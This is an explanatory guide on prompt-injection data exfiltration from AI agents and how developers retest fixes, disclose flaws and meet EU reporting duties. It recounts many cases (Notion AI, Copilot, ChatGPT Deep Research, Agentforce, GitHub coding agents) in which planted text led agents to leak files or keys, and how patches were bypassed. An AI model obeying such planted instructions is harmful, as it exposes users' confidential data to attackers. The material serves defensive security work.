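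Asking the user for approval can't prevent a leak if the data is sent before the user answers. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a test in which a user uploaded a job applicant's CV and asked Notion AI to update the notes in a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV made the agent gather the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and comments on candidates, and put them in the address of an image. Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside site, but only after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the attacker got the data whether the user accepted or refused.

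The Decoder reports that after an earlier leak in September 2025, Notion started requiring approval before its agents opened suspicious or model-generated links. In the later case, Notion also asked for approval, but it made the mistake of saving and displaying the edit before it had an answer.

Notion had a fix in production by 8 January 2026. PromptArmor describes it only as a fix for insecure document updates, so its scope is unclear. If Notion now waits for approval before saving an edit, users can prevent the leak by rejecting the edit, but a user who approves out of habit will still leak the tracker. PromptArmor also recommended a content security policy that blocks requests to unapproved domains, which would still apply if the user approved the edit. It also wanted Notion to ensure that its image service couldn't redirect requests to an attacker.

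An engineer can check the order of events by leaving the prompt unanswered and watching the network. If the marked string from the test file reaches an outside server, the prompt comes too late.

Some actions may also skip the approval prompt. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains that Copilot Cowork approved certain emails and Teams messages automatically, so it could send emails to its own user with images that leaked data. A developer deciding which actions need approval should trace everywhere the data could go after each one.

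A confirmation prompt is more useful if it shows people what data they would be sharing. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a system called Safe Url, which tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Marta would find it much easier to refuse if she saw her firm's price limits than if she saw only an unfamiliar web address. The system still has to detect the data first, and an attacker might try to disguise it.

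### Training and filtering the model

Model-level defences only make the model less likely to obey an attacker, so they fail the test at the start of this section, but they can still prevent many leaks. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5% to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts.

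Suppose an attacker sends one poisoned document to each of the assistant's 40,000 customers, and they all ask the assistant to summarize it. At the 40% success rate in the engineer's tests, 16,000 people would lose data. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would be an enormous improvement, but 40 people would still lose data.

A benchmark rate may not apply to a particular product. PromptArmor says its attack on Copilot Cowork had a high success rate against leading models, including Opus 4.7. One possible reason is that the attack needed only a message to the user's own inbox, which shows few signs of an attack.

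Filters have a similar weakness. Notion AI uses a language model to scan uploaded documents for attacks, and PromptArmor points out that planted text can manipulate the scanning model too. An attacker could also put the text in a web page or another source that Notion doesn't appear to scan.

Sometimes an attack contains nothing unusual for the model to notice. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an internal exercise persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of access keys and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, because the instructions came from the user, and a human contractor might well have followed them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the leak.

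Training takes time, and filters can add delay and block harmless work. But neither requires a new architecture, and both can also help against attacks that delete files or falsify answers. If an assistant has to email strangers, training and filters may be the main protection left once the developer has narrowed its access to data. The developer should then record that it relies mainly on them, and not close the report as if it had installed an enforced control.

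### Different fixes for two agents

The company behind Marta's assistant can fix most of the problem without rebuilding the assistant. If it permanently blocked outside images, customers would lose a few logos and product photographs. Engineers could then limit the assistant to files that the user selects, while they keep improving the model's resistance to manipulation. Adding labels throughout the product would take much longer. That work would be easier to justify if the company also wanted the assistant to send emails or fill in suppliers' web forms.

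The mail-sorting agent that the company hasn't launched yet is a better candidate for a new design. It reads strangers' messages automatically, so there is no user to consult, and it has only a few tasks. A model without tools could read each message separately and choose one category from a fixed list, and ordinary code could move the message to the matching folder. An attacker might still get an advertisement into the folder for urgent invoices, but the model couldn't leak the rest of the mailbox, because it would see only the attacker's message and could output only a category name.

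## Testing the fix against new attacks

Suppose the company has changed Marta's assistant and the engineer wants to close the report. Before the change, the engineer ran 100 attempts using variations on the researcher's quotation, and 30 leaked the price limits. She now runs the same 100 again and none leaks. She can't yet tell whether the company has fixed the leak or only made it harder to trigger with those particular words.

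### What a clean result proves

The attempts could have failed because the chat window no longer loads outside images, because the model is now less likely to follow instructions like those in the supplier's paragraph, or because a filter recognises that paragraph and little else. The engineer would see 100 failures in each case.

Something like the last case seems to have happened with Copilot Studio in 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how planted text could make a Copilot Studio agent leak data. Microsoft issued a fix within two months of the report, and Zenity's original injections stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the researchers infer from their own tests that it mainly filtered out their specific text. They could be wrong, since they couldn't inspect the fix directly as an engineer inside the company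 can.

A test with no leaks is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 100 attempts with no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, and getting it below 0.1% would take 2,995 attempts without a leak.

That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test set. If the engineer's 100 attempts were 20 wordings tried five times each, and success depends mostly on the wording, she has closer to 20 independent attempts, which gives a bound of about 14%.

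The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who adapts, because the engineer measured how well a typical wording works and the attacker will look for the best one. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past the new defence, and that wording works every time. A test of 100 random wordings would miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who practises on their own account would need about 1,000 tries on average to find it, and could then send it to all 40,000 customers.

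### The retest, step by step

The engineer can start with the cheapest test and change more each time.

| Step | What changes | What a leak would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the report | Only the repair | The repair doesn't work, or never reached this product |
| 2. Reword the planted text | Its language, tone and stated reason | The repair depends on wording |
| 3. Plant it somewhere else | A document, email, form, web page or saved memory | The repair covers only one way in |
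| 4. Try other channels | Every route by which the product can send data | The repair covers only one way out |
| 5. Let testers adapt | Anything, with full knowledge of the defence | The repair holds only against attackers who don't study it |

The replay needs a control, which the engineer can get by running it in a test copy with the repair switched off. If the quotation no longer leaks there either, her test has stopped working, perhaps because of an unrelated model update, and a clean result with the repair on would not show that the repair works.

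If the fix is an enforced control, she should also test it without the model, using a short script that writes an outside image address into the chat window, as a model that fully obeyed the attacker would. The control is ordinary code and should block the address every time, so she will learn more about it from a few of these attempts than from hundreds with a model that usually refuses to write the address.

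At every step, an attack succeeds if the marked string from the fake price file reaches the test server. Alarms and refusals are useful to record, but data can still leak when they occur.

### Changing the words and the way in

Rewording an attack should mean more than swapping synonyms. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new ways of stealing data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, a security company that had acquired the team behind EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes his team's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". For Marta's assistant, the engineer could try a paragraph that presents the price limits as a required part of the summary.

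She can use AI agents to write some of the versions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the Cato researchers used them to generate and test their prompts. Attackers can do the same, so a retest with ten handwritten variations is rather weak.

The next step is to test the fix with the attack text placed in a different input. Zenity had warned about agents that any incoming email could trigger. In November 2025, months after Microsoft's fix, Capsule Security got text into Copilot Studio agents through a public form on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. This flaw is called ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520). VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) explains that Copilot Studio added whatever a stranger typed in a comment field directly to the agent's own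 instructions. The agent then looked up customer data and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times (2026) later claimed that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", citing VentureBeat. VentureBeat's article doesn't support this, because it doesn't describe any test of the patched product. Its headline refers to Capsule's tests of the flaw, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the data was still leaked. Neither account explains what Microsoft changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the patch dealt with wording, model behaviour or the email channel.

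ShareLeak is therefore poor evidence that a repair failed, but it does help show how to run a retest. A tool meant to stop confidential data from leaving also missed the theft because it treated Outlook as an authorised route. An engineer who counted warnings would have recorded the defence as a success even though data was stolen. If every published test result included the date and version tested, nobody would have had to guess whether the test preceded the patch.

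### Trying other ways out

Salesforce's repairs to Agentforce show how a fix that blocks only one channel can fail. *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports Salesforce's statement that, after ForcedLeak, Noma's 2025 attack through the lapsed domain, its patches stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Capsule later planted text through a public sales form, much as Noma had, and had the agent email the customer records out. The list of trusted web addresses didn't stop this attack because Agentforce was allowed to send email. Capsule called the attack PipeLeak and found no limit on how many records it could take.

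Claw Times reports that Salesforce then "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human approval the default for email actions. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, had already objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation isn't really an agent. But he sells a competing defence, and approving emails is a much smaller burden than approving everything. Whoever runs the retest should still worry about the words "specific scenario", because an attacker can change the scenario.

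Microsoft 365 Copilot has had a longer series of leaks. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one that required a single click from the victim. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own site, with instructions for Copilot in the web address. Copilot's search page ran those instructions as if the victim had typed them, searched the victim's mailbox, and wrote an image address containing what it found.

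Two pieces of ordinary code should have stopped the data from leaving:

- Microsoft's software turned image code in an answer into harmless text, but only once Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image.
- The page's content security policy allowed images only from approved sites. Bing was one of them, and its image search would fetch any address it received, including one on the attacker's server.

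Neither attempt to close the channel depended on the model's judgement, so enforced controls need adversarial testing too, especially of when they take effect and what the approved sites can do.

Microsoft patched the chain as CVE-2026-42824, an ID it assigned on 4 June according to The Next Web. Varonis doesn't identify which part Microsoft changed. Varonis's attack needed all three flaws (the link that ran as a prompt, the late clean-up and the Bing request), so fixing any one would make a replay fail, but the other two might still be there for a different attack to use. An engineer with a chain like this should test the fix for each flaw separately, with the other flaws left open.

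Varonis first used the link technique against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. A retest should cover every product that shares the repaired feature.

SearchLeak wasn't an exact repeat of EchoLeak, which began with an email and didn't need a click. Both put stolen data in the address of an image, though, and by 2026 Microsoft's protection against that trick was incomplete. As TechRadar explains, the rules on loading images applied to the user's browser and not to Microsoft's other services. The ReLeak researchers used that gap in two of their three attacks:

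- Bing fetched an image address containing confidential information and so passed the information to the attacker.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service opened the address while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox got around the limits on network access.

The researchers weren't aware of any affected customers, and Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026. Two attacks within a year had now used Bing to carry data out. The public accounts don't establish whether both used the same Bing feature, so they don't show that Microsoft's June patch missed it. Still, anyone retesting SearchLeak had good reason to look for other ways to make Bing fetch an address.

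Other researchers found more leaks in Copilot products in the meantime. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a leak through a preview of web content (CVE-2026-24299). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports another, called CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with planted memories. Microsoft patched both.

For Marta's assistant, the engineer could put the address of her test server in every kind of output the product can create, such as a chat answer, a saved document, a calendar entry and an email draft. She should then leave the server running for a day or two, because a program that scans files may not visit the address immediately. Any request the server receives points to a channel she needs to investigate.

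### Letting testers adapt to the defence

In June 2025 the security company Radware reported to OpenAI that a planted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out the contents of a Gmail inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) stresses that the data left from OpenAI's own servers, so neither the user nor their employer could see this happen. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

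*ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) explains that after the fix, ChatGPT could open only web addresses it was given in full and could no longer build new ones by adding the user's data. This would have blocked a replay of ShadowLeak and any rewording that still asked ChatGPT to build an address.

Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, worked without breaking the new rule. The planted email supplied a separate, complete web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen information by opening the matching addresses in order. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company reported the attack on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Particle.news, in *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, reports that OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails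 the agent may open, which was another change to the channel.

Radware's researchers found the second attack by asking what the first repair still allowed. They got around a rule about memory the same way. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used connected services such as Gmail, so the researchers had it read its memory first and the planted email afterwards. Instructions saved in the memory then made ChatGPT repeat the leak in later conversations.

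A version of the letter-by-letter method also worked against Claude when Ayush Paul used it in 2026, months after Radware had published ZombieAgent. Developers should therefore add attacks on competitors' products to their own tests as soon as those attacks appear.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. For most defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates close to zero. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones.

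This result is evidence against relying on filters and training, but the nine-in-ten failure rate doesn't necessarily apply to every repair. The attackers in the study had considerable resources, and they mainly targeted defences that try to recognise or resist an attack. An adaptive tester would have to find another channel or a mistake in the code to get past an enforced control.

The engineer can run a modest version of this test by giving two colleagues who didn't build the fix its source code and three days, with a reward for getting a marked string out. They should be free to spread an attack over several messages, because Capsule found that each message could look harmless when checked alone. If they fail, the time limit lets the company report a specific result it can defend, that two people with the source code found nothing in three days, though this is a weaker claim than "secure".

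### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Developers often cite a low attack success rate as evidence that a fix works, taking the figure either from their own tests or from the document published with a new model. The figures below for attacks on language models or agents each measure something different.

| Reported rate | Who was attacking, and what | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
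| 0.8% | Contest entrants, against a simulated email assistant in LLMail-Inject's first phase | Every submission, including failed experiments |
| About 0.1% | A Gray Swan benchmark, against Claude Opus 4.7 | Single attempts |
| About 5% to 6% | The same benchmark, with up to 100 adaptive attempts | Whole series of attempts |
| Above 90% for most defences | Researchers tuning attacks to each of 12 defences | Attacks after tuning |
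| 100% | Radware, against ChatGPT | Tests of one improved attack |

Claude Opus 4.7 was tested as a model in a benchmark, while the email assistant in the contest was a complete simulated product with its own defences. The contestants' careless attempts also lower the contest average. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 4.7 was eight times safer than the email assistant.

Even Anthropic's two figures for the same model aren't interchangeable. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, compared with the 5% to 6% that Anthropic reports. Some of the difference may be rounding. It is also plausible that attacks succeed easily in a few test cases and fail in others no matter how many attempts are made. The average would then badly understate the risk for a developer whose system resembles one of the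 easy cases.

A rate can also improve without making users much safer. If a company trains its model on a public set of attacks, the model will probably do better on that set than on the attacks someone writes next month. The engineer's own comparison, 30 leaks in 100 before the repair and none after, avoids some of these problems because the product, the attacks and the counting method stayed the same. She should keep part of her test set away from the people who train the model, so it stays useful for testing the next repair.

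### When to close the report

A report should stay open as long as anyone knows of an attack that can still send a user's data to a stranger and that the developer could reasonably block, even if the attack rarely succeeds. A developer who waited until no attack could possibly work would never close a report.

For Marta's leak, the engineer could close the report once:

- the quotation leaks with the repair switched off and doesn't leak with it switched on;
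- the script that imitates an obedient model can't get an outside image to load;
- the phone app and every other product that displays the assistant's answers have passed the same test;
- testers who knew how the block worked have failed to get a marked string out in the agreed time;
- the researcher has had a chance to try the repaired product;
- the company has added the attack to the tests it runs before changing the model, tools or settings.

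The last condition matters more for agents than for a supplier portal, because a new connector could reopen the leak a month later even if nobody changes the code that blocks images.

Other repairs lead to different decisions.

| Repair | Result of the retest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code blocks the channel | Nothing arrives, even with an obedient script | Close as fixed |
| Code blocks the channel | Data leaves by an unrelated channel | Close the first report and open another |
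| A filter blocks the reported text | A reworded version leaks | Keep open, because the repair failed |
| Training or filtering, although code could close the channel | No leaks in 100 attempts | Keep open as "mitigated" until someone closes the channel |
| Training or filtering, and the product needs the channel | Rare leaks under adaptive testing | Record an accepted risk, with a named owner and a review date |

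The last row covers products such as the assistant that has to email strangers, where keeping the report open would give engineers nothing specific to finish. The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to withdraw the feature, and should review the decision whenever the assistant gains access to more data.

If a leak survives a published fix, the developer also has to decide whether it needs a new CVE ID. The CVE Program's Rule 4.2.8 covers incomplete fixes. The remaining flaw usually gets its own ID, so that people who installed the first fix know they are still exposed. Apache assigned a second ID, CVE-2021-45046, in December 2021 after its first fix for Log4j, a widely used logging program, turned out to be incomplete.

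Suppose the company had announced a filter as its fix for Marta's leak, and a researcher then got the price limits out with a reworded paragraph. The remaining leak should get a new ID, because the same file is still leaving through the same image request. The company can't cite rule 4.1.6, on imperfect defences, to avoid assigning one after presenting the filter as a complete repair.

A leak that needs a separate repair is a new vulnerability, not a sign that the earlier fix was incomplete. Microsoft assigned three IDs to the three ReLeak attacks, which fits this approach, even though all three began with Copilot following instructions in a stranger's email.

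## Telling users, the public and the authorities

Blocking outside images stops Marta's assistant from leaking more files, but her firm still doesn't know whether a supplier has already read its price limits. The company that makes the assistant may be the only one able to find out, and under European law it may have only 24 hours to report a real theft. The company should start investigating as soon as an engineer confirms the leak, without waiting for the repair.

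### Searching the logs for earlier use

The search should cover the whole period in which the assistant could leak data this way, which may have begun months before the report. For Marta's assistant, that period began once the chat window could load outside images and the assistant could open the shared drive. The engineer can search for signs of each stage of the attack.

| Record | What to search for | What the search can miss |
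|---|---|---|
| Documents the assistant read | The researcher's paragraph and similar hidden text | New wordings and deleted files |
| Tool requests | Confidential files opened during an unrelated task | Theft of files that the task did need |
| Saved answers | Image addresses on unfamiliar servers, especially long ones | Deleted conversations |
| Outgoing requests | Connections to those servers | Requests from a user's own browser |

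The saved answers are the best place to start, because an image address used in this attack contains the stolen data. A program can extract the image addresses, so someone needs to open a conversation only if its address looks suspicious, instead of reading the conversations of 40,000 customers. The results will also include the researcher's tests and the engineer's own, which she can filter out by checking the account names and the marked strings.

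Attackers may also hide the evidence of a leak. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes how someone who had tricked a coding agent into posting passwords could rename the proposed code change that triggered the leak, close it and delete the agent's message, so that the visible conversation looked harmless. The search should therefore include records that an attacker can't edit.

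If the search finds nothing, the company still can't be sure that nobody used the flaw. If the company keeps the agent's answers for 90 days and the flaw was open for a year, it can check only about a quarter of that time. It should tell customers which dates it searched and which records were missing.

### What the law requires after a real theft

If the search finds a real price file in an image address, and the server belongs to neither the researcher nor the company, the company should contact Marta's firm that day and say which file leaked, when, and where it went. The firm can then change its negotiating plans before it next meets the supplier. A customer whose password leaked would need to change it, even after the company fixes the assistant.

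The discovery may also start a legal deadline. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
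- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available.

It must also inform the affected users. These duties apply to products that were already on sale when the rules took effect.

Under the Act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. A researcher's successful test with invented files doesn't meet that definition, however serious the flaw is. The Act separately requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security.

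It isn't always clear whether an agent falls under the Act. A phone app sold in the EU does, and the servers it needs to work can count as part of the product. A service that people use only through a browser may fall outside it. The company should ask a lawyer about this before it receives its first report, because 24 hours is very little time to settle the question.

The notification duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply when a security failure exposes personal data, whether or not anyone meant harm. The organisation that decides how the data is used, usually Marta's firm, must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A supplier that handles the data on the firm's behalf must inform the firm without undue delay. In November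 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

| What happened | Report under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Notification under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher leaked invented files from their own account | No | No |
| A researcher accidentally received a real customer's personal data | Not as an exploited vulnerability | Possibly, depending on the risk |
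| A criminal took Marta's price limits | Yes, if the product is covered | Only if the file contains personal data |
| A criminal took a list of job applicants | Yes, if the product is covered | Very likely |
| A chatbot showed one user another's medical record, with no attacker | Possibly, as a severe incident | Very likely |

Customers' contracts may also require notice sooner or in more cases. The GDPR might not cover the price limits, even if they are the most valuable file Marta's firm has.

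### Agreeing a date with the reporter

The researcher will usually want to publish, and the company will want to finish the repair first. They can agree on a date early and move it if something changes. If criminals are exploiting the flaw, that would be a reason to publish sooner, since users can't defend themselves against an attack they haven't heard of. It might be worth waiting a few weeks after the repair if customers have to update a phone app to get it.

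A company that rejects a security report gives up most of its influence over when the findings are published. When PromptArmor privately reported the leak from Notion's hiring tracker, Notion closed the report as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor then published its findings, and Notion fixed the flaw afterwards. In between, Notion's users were exposed to a published attack that still worked, which a short delay in publication could have prevented. It's hard to blame PromptArmor, because a company that considers a report inapplicable has no obvious reason to ask the researcher to delay publication.

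The security researcher Michael Bargury objects to private reporting of injections more generally. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on mbgsec, he argues that prompt injection can't be fixed and that blocking one prompt "creates an illusion of security". Another working prompt will turn up, often on the same day. If the developer then announces a fix, customers may relax even though an attacker can still take over the agent.

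Bargury would treat injections like malware. Security teams share each new malicious program quickly so that others can defend themselves, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He considers a successful injection a demonstration of the vendor's design choice to give the agent powers that an attacker can use. Customers need to see such demonstrations to decide how much risk they will accept.

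He is right about repairs that block only the reported words. Customers gain very little from keeping a report secret while the developer builds such a filter.

But a private delay is worthwhile when the developer can close the route the data leaves by. The company behind Marta's assistant can block outside images in a day. If the researcher had published the attack a week earlier, criminals could have copied it while the images still loaded. Bargury allows for this, writing that vendors can take risks without realising it, that disclosure helps when a vulnerability can be fixed, and that reports should be about the agent's architecture.

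His comparison with malware also supports more caution than he suggests. As he mentions, security teams publicly share a malicious file's hash, a short code that identifies the file but can't be used to attack anyone. But anyone who sees a working injection can copy and send it. The closer equivalent would be to announce that documents can make the assistant leak files through images, without publishing the paragraph that triggers the leak.

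Developers and researchers can combine the two positions. They can keep the details of a specific open channel private for a short, agreed period while the developer closes it. Meanwhile, the developer can say publicly that its agent may follow instructions in documents it reads, since attackers already know this about every current model.

### When to assign a CVE ID

Under rule 4.2.2 of the CVE Program, a CNA should publicly disclose and assign an ID to a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that requires anyone other than the CNA or the supplier to act or assess their risk. Marta's leak meets both conditions, because a stranger could take confidential files and her firm has to work out whether any of its files were taken.

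Rule 4.2.7 recommends that CNAs assign IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. The CNA can publish the record before there is a fix, listing whatever protection is available, and should update it when one arrives.

If a CNA assigns an ID and nobody discloses the vulnerability, the CNA has to reject the ID. Once the CNA has made an ID public, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. It must also give the ID to the person who reported the vulnerability, who can then use it in their own account of it.

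The unreleased mail-sorting agent would probably not get an ID, because under the rules, products that have never been publicly available should not get one. The company can simply tell its 30 testers.

#### If the supplier declines

If the supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it usually gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public.

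| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | The organisation that oversees the supplier's CNA decides whether it is a vulnerability. If so, it must have another CNA assign an ID within a further 72 hours |
| The flaw is not public, and the supplier says it is not a vulnerability | The researcher has to use the programme's dispute process |
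| The flaw is not public, and the supplier accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign an ID | A researcher who is a CNA with the right scope may assign one, and a "CNA of last resort" can be asked to |

A CNA can't use its own terms to avoid this process. If everyone requesting an ID must accept conditions that would prevent publication, the CNA loses its right to decide first. A company whose only reporting route is a bounty programme with a strict confidentiality clause should therefore add a route without that clause.

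#### Services that the developer repairs for everyone

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A developer in this position may see little point in a CVE ID, since customers can't act on it. Publishing more records also makes more work for security teams, who have to sort through all of them. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expects about 70,000 new CVE records in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025.

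That argument is reasonable for a minor flaw but weak for one that exposed confidential files. A customer may need to replace passwords, warn its own clients or check whether anyone took data before the repair. These all count as action or risk assessment by others under rule 4.2.2, even if the customer installs nothing. The rules also forbid a CNA from refusing an ID solely because the product is a cloud service, and Microsoft assigned an ID to EchoLeak. A service without version numbers can still have a record, since the record can identify the affected product by date.

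### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that had worked against coding agents from three large companies. All three had paid him or his colleagues for reporting it. Lyons found that none of the companies had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory.

The agents ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a code repository. A project might have an agent review each pull request or answer each new issue. The agent needs access keys to do this, and the project's owners store them where it runs. But on a public repository, strangers can write pull requests and issues that the agent will read.

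Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli*, called the attack Comment and Control because it needs no outside server. The attacker writes instructions in a GitHub comment or title, the agent follows them, and the stolen keys also appear on GitHub. Two of the three attacks required no action from anyone at the targeted project. Guan worked alone on the first agent, and researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him with the others.

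#### Anthropic

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the title of each pull request straight into the model's instructions and let the model run commands in an environment that contained the project's keys. Guan put instructions in a title, and Claude published the keys in its review as though they were a security finding. The keys also appeared in the GitHub Actions log, where few people would notice them.

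He reported the flaw in October 2025, at first demonstrating it with a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal keys, and he showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, which is critical, and paid him $100.

Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It updated the documentation to tell people to use the tool only on pull requests they trust, and recommended that projects require approval before the tool runs on outsiders' work. It also blocked one of the commands Guan had used. Guan objected that another command would reveal the same keys, and said the tool should allow only the few commands a review needs. He told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the change.

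Anthropic's position has some merit. As Guan acknowledges, GitHub by default withholds a project's keys when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, so a project was exposed only if it had changed that default. A tool can also have a limited purpose, and the CVE rules generally don't treat well-documented changes made by users as vulnerabilities.

Anthropic updated its warning after Guan's report, but people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the documentation. Users would also naturally run a security reviewer on strangers' code. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, so it should have published an advisory, whether or not it assigned an ID.

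#### Google

Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues on GitHub. Researchers added comments to an issue, including a fake "trusted content" section, and Gemini posted its own access key where anyone could read it. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

None of the accounts explains why Google did not publish an advisory. Guan later told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added instructions on how the model should behave but did not change the tools it could use. Because this is a model-level defence, Google could accurately have claimed in an advisory only that the attack was now less likely to work. Google may have found that awkward to publish, but projects that rely on the agent needed to know it.

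#### GitHub

GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code in response to issues that people assign to it. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a developer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only an innocent request.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had built three enforced controls against key theft. A filter removed keys from the environment where the agent ran commands, a scanner looked for them in code the agent was about to publish, and a firewall limited which sites it could contact. Guan got past all three. The filter didn't cover other programs running on the same machine, the scanner didn't recognise encoded keys, and the firewall had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent could publish the encoded keys there in a pull request.

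GitHub first closed the report, saying that it already knew about the issue, that the risk wasn't significant and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to stop this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

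A known limitation can still expose users, and under rule 4.2.7 the lack of a fix is no reason to withhold an ID. In GitHub's case, the evidence of a security boundary was also unusually clear, because GitHub had written a filter to enforce one.

#### What users could have done with an advisory

Many projects pin their automation to one version of a tool so that a bad update can't break it or introduce malicious code. This is good practice, but these projects don't receive fixes until somebody changes the version. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users still on a vulnerable version who might never find out. Lyons asked all three companies for comment and received no reply.

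The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE ID, and that without an advisory a security team has nothing to track. Even with an update, users still needed to replace any keys the agents might have exposed, check the GitHub Actions logs, and look for hidden text in issues they had assigned to Copilot.

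The Next Web adds that vulnerabilities of this kind are "already being exploited in the wild", but it doesn't identify any victims of these three attacks. The published evidence shows that researchers could steal keys from the agents, but not that criminals did.

The companies had a plausible reason for caution, since an advisory might have taught attackers a method that still partly worked. That reason weakened once each company had made its change and paid the researcher, and it disappeared when Guan published. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules came later, so no one can be accused of breaking it. Under the current rules, the CNA should disclose and assign an ID to each of the three flaws it accepts as a vulnerability, because all three could cause significant harm and required users to act.

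### Two later flaws that received CVE IDs

Other researchers soon found different flaws in the same families of products. Two of these received IDs in June 2026.

| | Comment and Control, Claude version | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Claude Code | Gemini CLI and its GitHub action |
| Flaw | A planted title made the agent publish keys | An approved website could be used to carry data out | A malicious settings file could run commands outside the sandbox |
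| Affected versions | None published | 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 | Before 0.39.1, or 0.1.22 for the GitHub action |
| Severity | 9.4, critical | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
| Vendor's notice | Documentation | Advisory and CVE record | Advisory and CVE record |

CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) describes the first. Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking its user. Anyone can publish files there, and the site counts their downloads. Planted text could make Claude Code download an attacker's files in a pattern that encoded private data, which the attacker could read from the download counts. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

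The flaw came from an over-broad list of approved sites. The record classifies it as that and as an exposure of sensitive information, and does not use the entry for prompt injection. This is close to Thacker's advice to name the actual bug.

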